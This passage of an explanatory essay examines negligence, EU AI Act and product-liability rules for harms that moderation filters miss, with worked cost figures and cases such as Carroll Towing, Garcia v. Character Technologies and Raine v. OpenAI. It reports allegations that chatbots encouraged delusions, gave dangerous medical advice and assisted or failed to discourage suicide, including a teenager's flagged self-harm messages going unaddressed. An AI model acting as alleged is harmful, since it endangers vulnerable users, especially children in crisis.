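The injured user signed none of these contracts but can still sue for negligence. To win, the user generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the harm.

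The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that its owner's duty depended on three quantities: the burden of a precaution (*B*), the probability of the accident (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

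*B* < *P* × *L*

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the relevant figure is how much they lower the probability of harm. Suppose a filter costs $20,000 a year to integrate and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million harm from 2 to 1 per cent. It avoids an expected loss of 1 per cent of $5 million, or $50,000 a year, which is more than it costs. A developer who does without it is therefore negligent by this test.

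The same method applies to each further precaution (the figures are invented).

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm avoided | Does the developer owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a filter in-house | $200,000 | From 2% to 1% | $50,000 | No |
| Connect a supplier's free filter | $20,000 | From 2% to 1% | $50,000 | Yes |
| Add a second filter | $20,000 | From 1% to 0.8% | $10,000 | No |
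| Have a person review uncertain cases | $15,000 | From 1% to 0.6% | $20,000 | Yes |

The first two rows show how a free tool can increase a developer's legal exposure. Before the tool existed, the developer could reasonably go without a filter, because building one cost four times the harm it would avoid. Once a supplier offers a free one, the same developer with the same chatbot is negligent if it doesn't connect the filter. The developer's exposure increases without any contract transferring liability from the supplier, because the law requires more care when care costs less.

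The calculation should also include false alarms. If blocking harmless messages also lost the developer $35,000 a year in profit, the free filter's full cost would be $55,000, and the developer would no longer have a duty to use it. In practice, nobody knows the chance of a rare disaster to within one percentage point. Courts weigh the same factors without putting numbers on them, and juries seldom see the formula.

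### The tugboats without radios

A developer might reply that few companies of its size use a filter. Judge Learned Hand rejected that kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928, two tugs lost their barges and cargoes of coal in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a suitable set cost little and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

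Like a tug's radio receiver, a free filter is cheap, widely available and useful against a known danger. But a filter also blocks harmless messages every day, while a receiver doesn't stop a tug from sailing in good weather. The case for holding a developer liable for not using a filter is therefore strongest when its users include children or people in crisis, because one missed message can do great harm, and weak when the developer is a shop whose assistant discusses delivery dates.

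The reasoning also applies to developers who have a filter. Using the same tool as everyone else is evidence of care, but not conclusive evidence. Qwen3Guard, for example, missed far fewer harmful prompts than OpenAI's endpoint in the BELLS-O audit, so a lawyer for an injured user could ask why the developer hadn't switched. The developer could answer that running its own model costs more, or that one audit proves little, and a court would have to compare the cost of switching with the harm that switching would have prevented.

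Warnings from the supplier make some of these arguments easier for the user to make. A developer who relied on OpenAI's endpoint to detect child sexual abuse, against OpenAI's advice, would have trouble claiming to be surprised by the gap.

### What a filter's records can prove

In a negligence case, the user also has to show that the filter would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Test results give a rough answer. OpenAI's endpoint caught most of the harmful prompts in BELLS-O, so it would probably have caught a typical one, but Llama Guard 4 caught fewer than half of the unsafe replies in Meta's non-English tests. Running the actual messages through the filter is a better method, but it works only if someone still has the version that was available at the time, which is another reason to record which version an application used.

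Logs can help a developer defend itself by showing that it chose its threshold after testing, reviewed the flags and acted on them. They can also seriously damage its defence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the company never ended the conversations. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

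If the allegation is right, the classifier worked and the failure came afterwards. A developer who connects a moderation API and ignores the scores could face the same accusation. This might tempt some developers to go without a filter, but they would then have to explain why they didn't install a free one.

A filter supplier may owe a duty to the developer's users too, even if it charges nothing. Under a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, someone who takes on a service to protect others, paid or not, can be liable for doing it carelessly. The rule applies only if the carelessness increased the risk, the supplier took over someone else's duty, or people relied on the service. A developer that drops its own checks because it trusts a supplier's filter is clearly relying on it. The supplier would point out that it tells developers in its documentation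 not to do this. No court seems to have applied the rule to a moderation API.

### Europe's AI Act and its exemption for open tools

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and judging whether someone should get a loan. Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes one substantially, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. A recruitment agency that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants would become the provider. It would then have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

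The original supplier stops being the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate and share the information the agency needs. It can very easily avoid even this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

Filters come under a separate paragraph of Article 25. Any company that supplies a tool, service or component for a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

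The duty to sign an agreement applies to OpenAI's moderation endpoint because it is proprietary, even though it is free. Qwen3Guard is probably exempt because it has an open licence and a narrow purpose. The status of gpt-oss-safeguard is less clear. It has an open licence, but OpenAI built it from a general-purpose model, and lawyers could argue about whether it still is one.

The Act's exemption for open tools protects people who publish useful software but have no legal department. It also leaves a developer that uses an exempt guard model with all the provider's duties and no right to the supplier's help. The Act's preamble encourages suppliers of open tools to publish documentation such as model cards, but does not require it. The developer can at least inspect and test the weights, which it can't do with a hosted service.

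The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25, do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. They will start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, they will usually not cover an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Authorities will enforce the duties with fines, but the Act does not itself give injured people a right to claim compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier but dropped it in 2025.

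### Strict liability for software from 9 December

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation. Member states have to apply it to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

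The directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product, and it also covers component makers. If a developer builds a defective filter into its application and the filter makes the application defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the developer or the filter's maker. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes that person, so a cap of 12 months' fees would not apply. The two companies can still dispute how to split the bill afterwards, and the indemnities may matter then.

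A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the developer's instructions. A supplier could use this defence against a developer who raised the threshold to 0.95 and then missed a message that scored 0.9. The defence would be much weaker if the developer had kept the supplier's default threshold.

The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Software can be free of charge and still be commercial, so a lab's guard model is a borderline case, and the lab's reasons for giving it away could become evidence in court. If the model qualifies for the exclusion, a developer who builds it into a commercial product is solely liable for the model's defects.

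The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so it excludes insults, discrimination and lost business. It is unclear how far it covers harm caused by words. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing dangerous advice about treating pain with grated horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. That case concerned a printed paper under the old directive. A court might treat a chatbot differently because its maker designs how it answers, but none has yet had to decide this under the new rules.

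### What American courts have and haven't decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the closest American case on the liability of an upstream supplier. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which made the app, and Google, where the company's founders had earlier worked on the underlying technology. Google argued that it had not designed or run the app.

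In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the claims, including those against Google. Under American product law, a component maker is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Conway found that Garcia had plausibly alleged such participation. She also let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. She treated the app as a product, at least where the alleged defect was in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. She declined, at that stage, to rule that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

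A judge considering a motion to dismiss has to assume that the alleged facts are true. The ruling therefore established only that Garcia could try to prove her case. Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and with families in several other states, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

The reasoning would probably protect a company that publishes a guard model and has no contact with the developers who use it. A supplier whose engineers choose a customer's categories and thresholds would be closer to Google's alleged position. This gives suppliers a legal reason to avoid working closely with customers, although small developers most need the help.

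Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. The October cases are less than two months old.

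In those cases, OpenAI is answering for its own consumer product, so there is no developer it could shift liability to. The cases could still affect developers, because if a court decided what safeguards a chatbot for teenagers needs, lawyers would judge other companies' chatbots by the same standard, including those whose only safeguard is a free moderation filter.

American law protects companies more when a filter blocks too much than when it misses harmful material. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It also protects companies that give others the technical means to remove such material. A federal appeals court applied this second protection in *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), in which a software maker sued a security company for blocking its programs. A person whose harmless posts disappear from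 ten forums that use the same filter would therefore struggle to sue either the forums or the filter's supplier. Because most of the legal risk comes from misses, developers have a reason to set a low threshold for blocking and accept the false alarms.

### Who is better placed to prevent the harm

A developer is liable for what its filter misses, whether it built the filter itself or uses OpenAI's. In its terms, the supplier mostly declines to share liability that the developer already had, so the criticism that suppliers shift liability is only partly right for filters.

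The charge is fairer when it concerns the model. The lab built the system that wrote the harmful reply, and without a contract it might have to pay part of the damages. A lab that requires the developer to indemnify it against every claim about the developer's application is trying to shift that part to the developer. A free filter strengthens the lab's position, because the lab can argue that it offered a precaution and the developer didn't use it.

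Suppliers can reply that the developer knows the use best, which is a good argument for leaving most decisions about a filter to the developer. Only the developer knows whether its users are children or film historians, and only the developer can call for help or close an account. Making suppliers pay for every miss would also end the free tools. Suppose 100,000 developers used one free filter and each still had a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $5 million harm. A supplier responsible for a tenth of the damage would owe about $500 million a year, with no revenue from the filter to cover it.

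But a developer who knows how its application is used still can't easily find out how much a filter misses at its default setting, or when the supplier has retrained it. Microsoft's guide reverses the labels on its filter settings, so a developer who wanted the strictest filter could choose "high" and get the weakest one. Under Microsoft's terms, the developer would still be solely responsible for the application.

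It would make more sense for each side to answer for what it controls. The developer would be responsible for choosing a suitable tool, setting the threshold and responding to flags, and the supplier for the accuracy of what it publishes and for giving notice of changes. But small developers can't negotiate such terms, and a supplier that bears none of the cost of accidents has little reason to offer them.

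OpenAI's agreement already partly creates such a division of liability, because the company promises that its services will match their documentation. If OpenAI published the endpoint's miss rate at a stated threshold, developers could hold it to that figure under the existing contract. The cap would still keep damages small. The promise also gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to advise against publishing the number.
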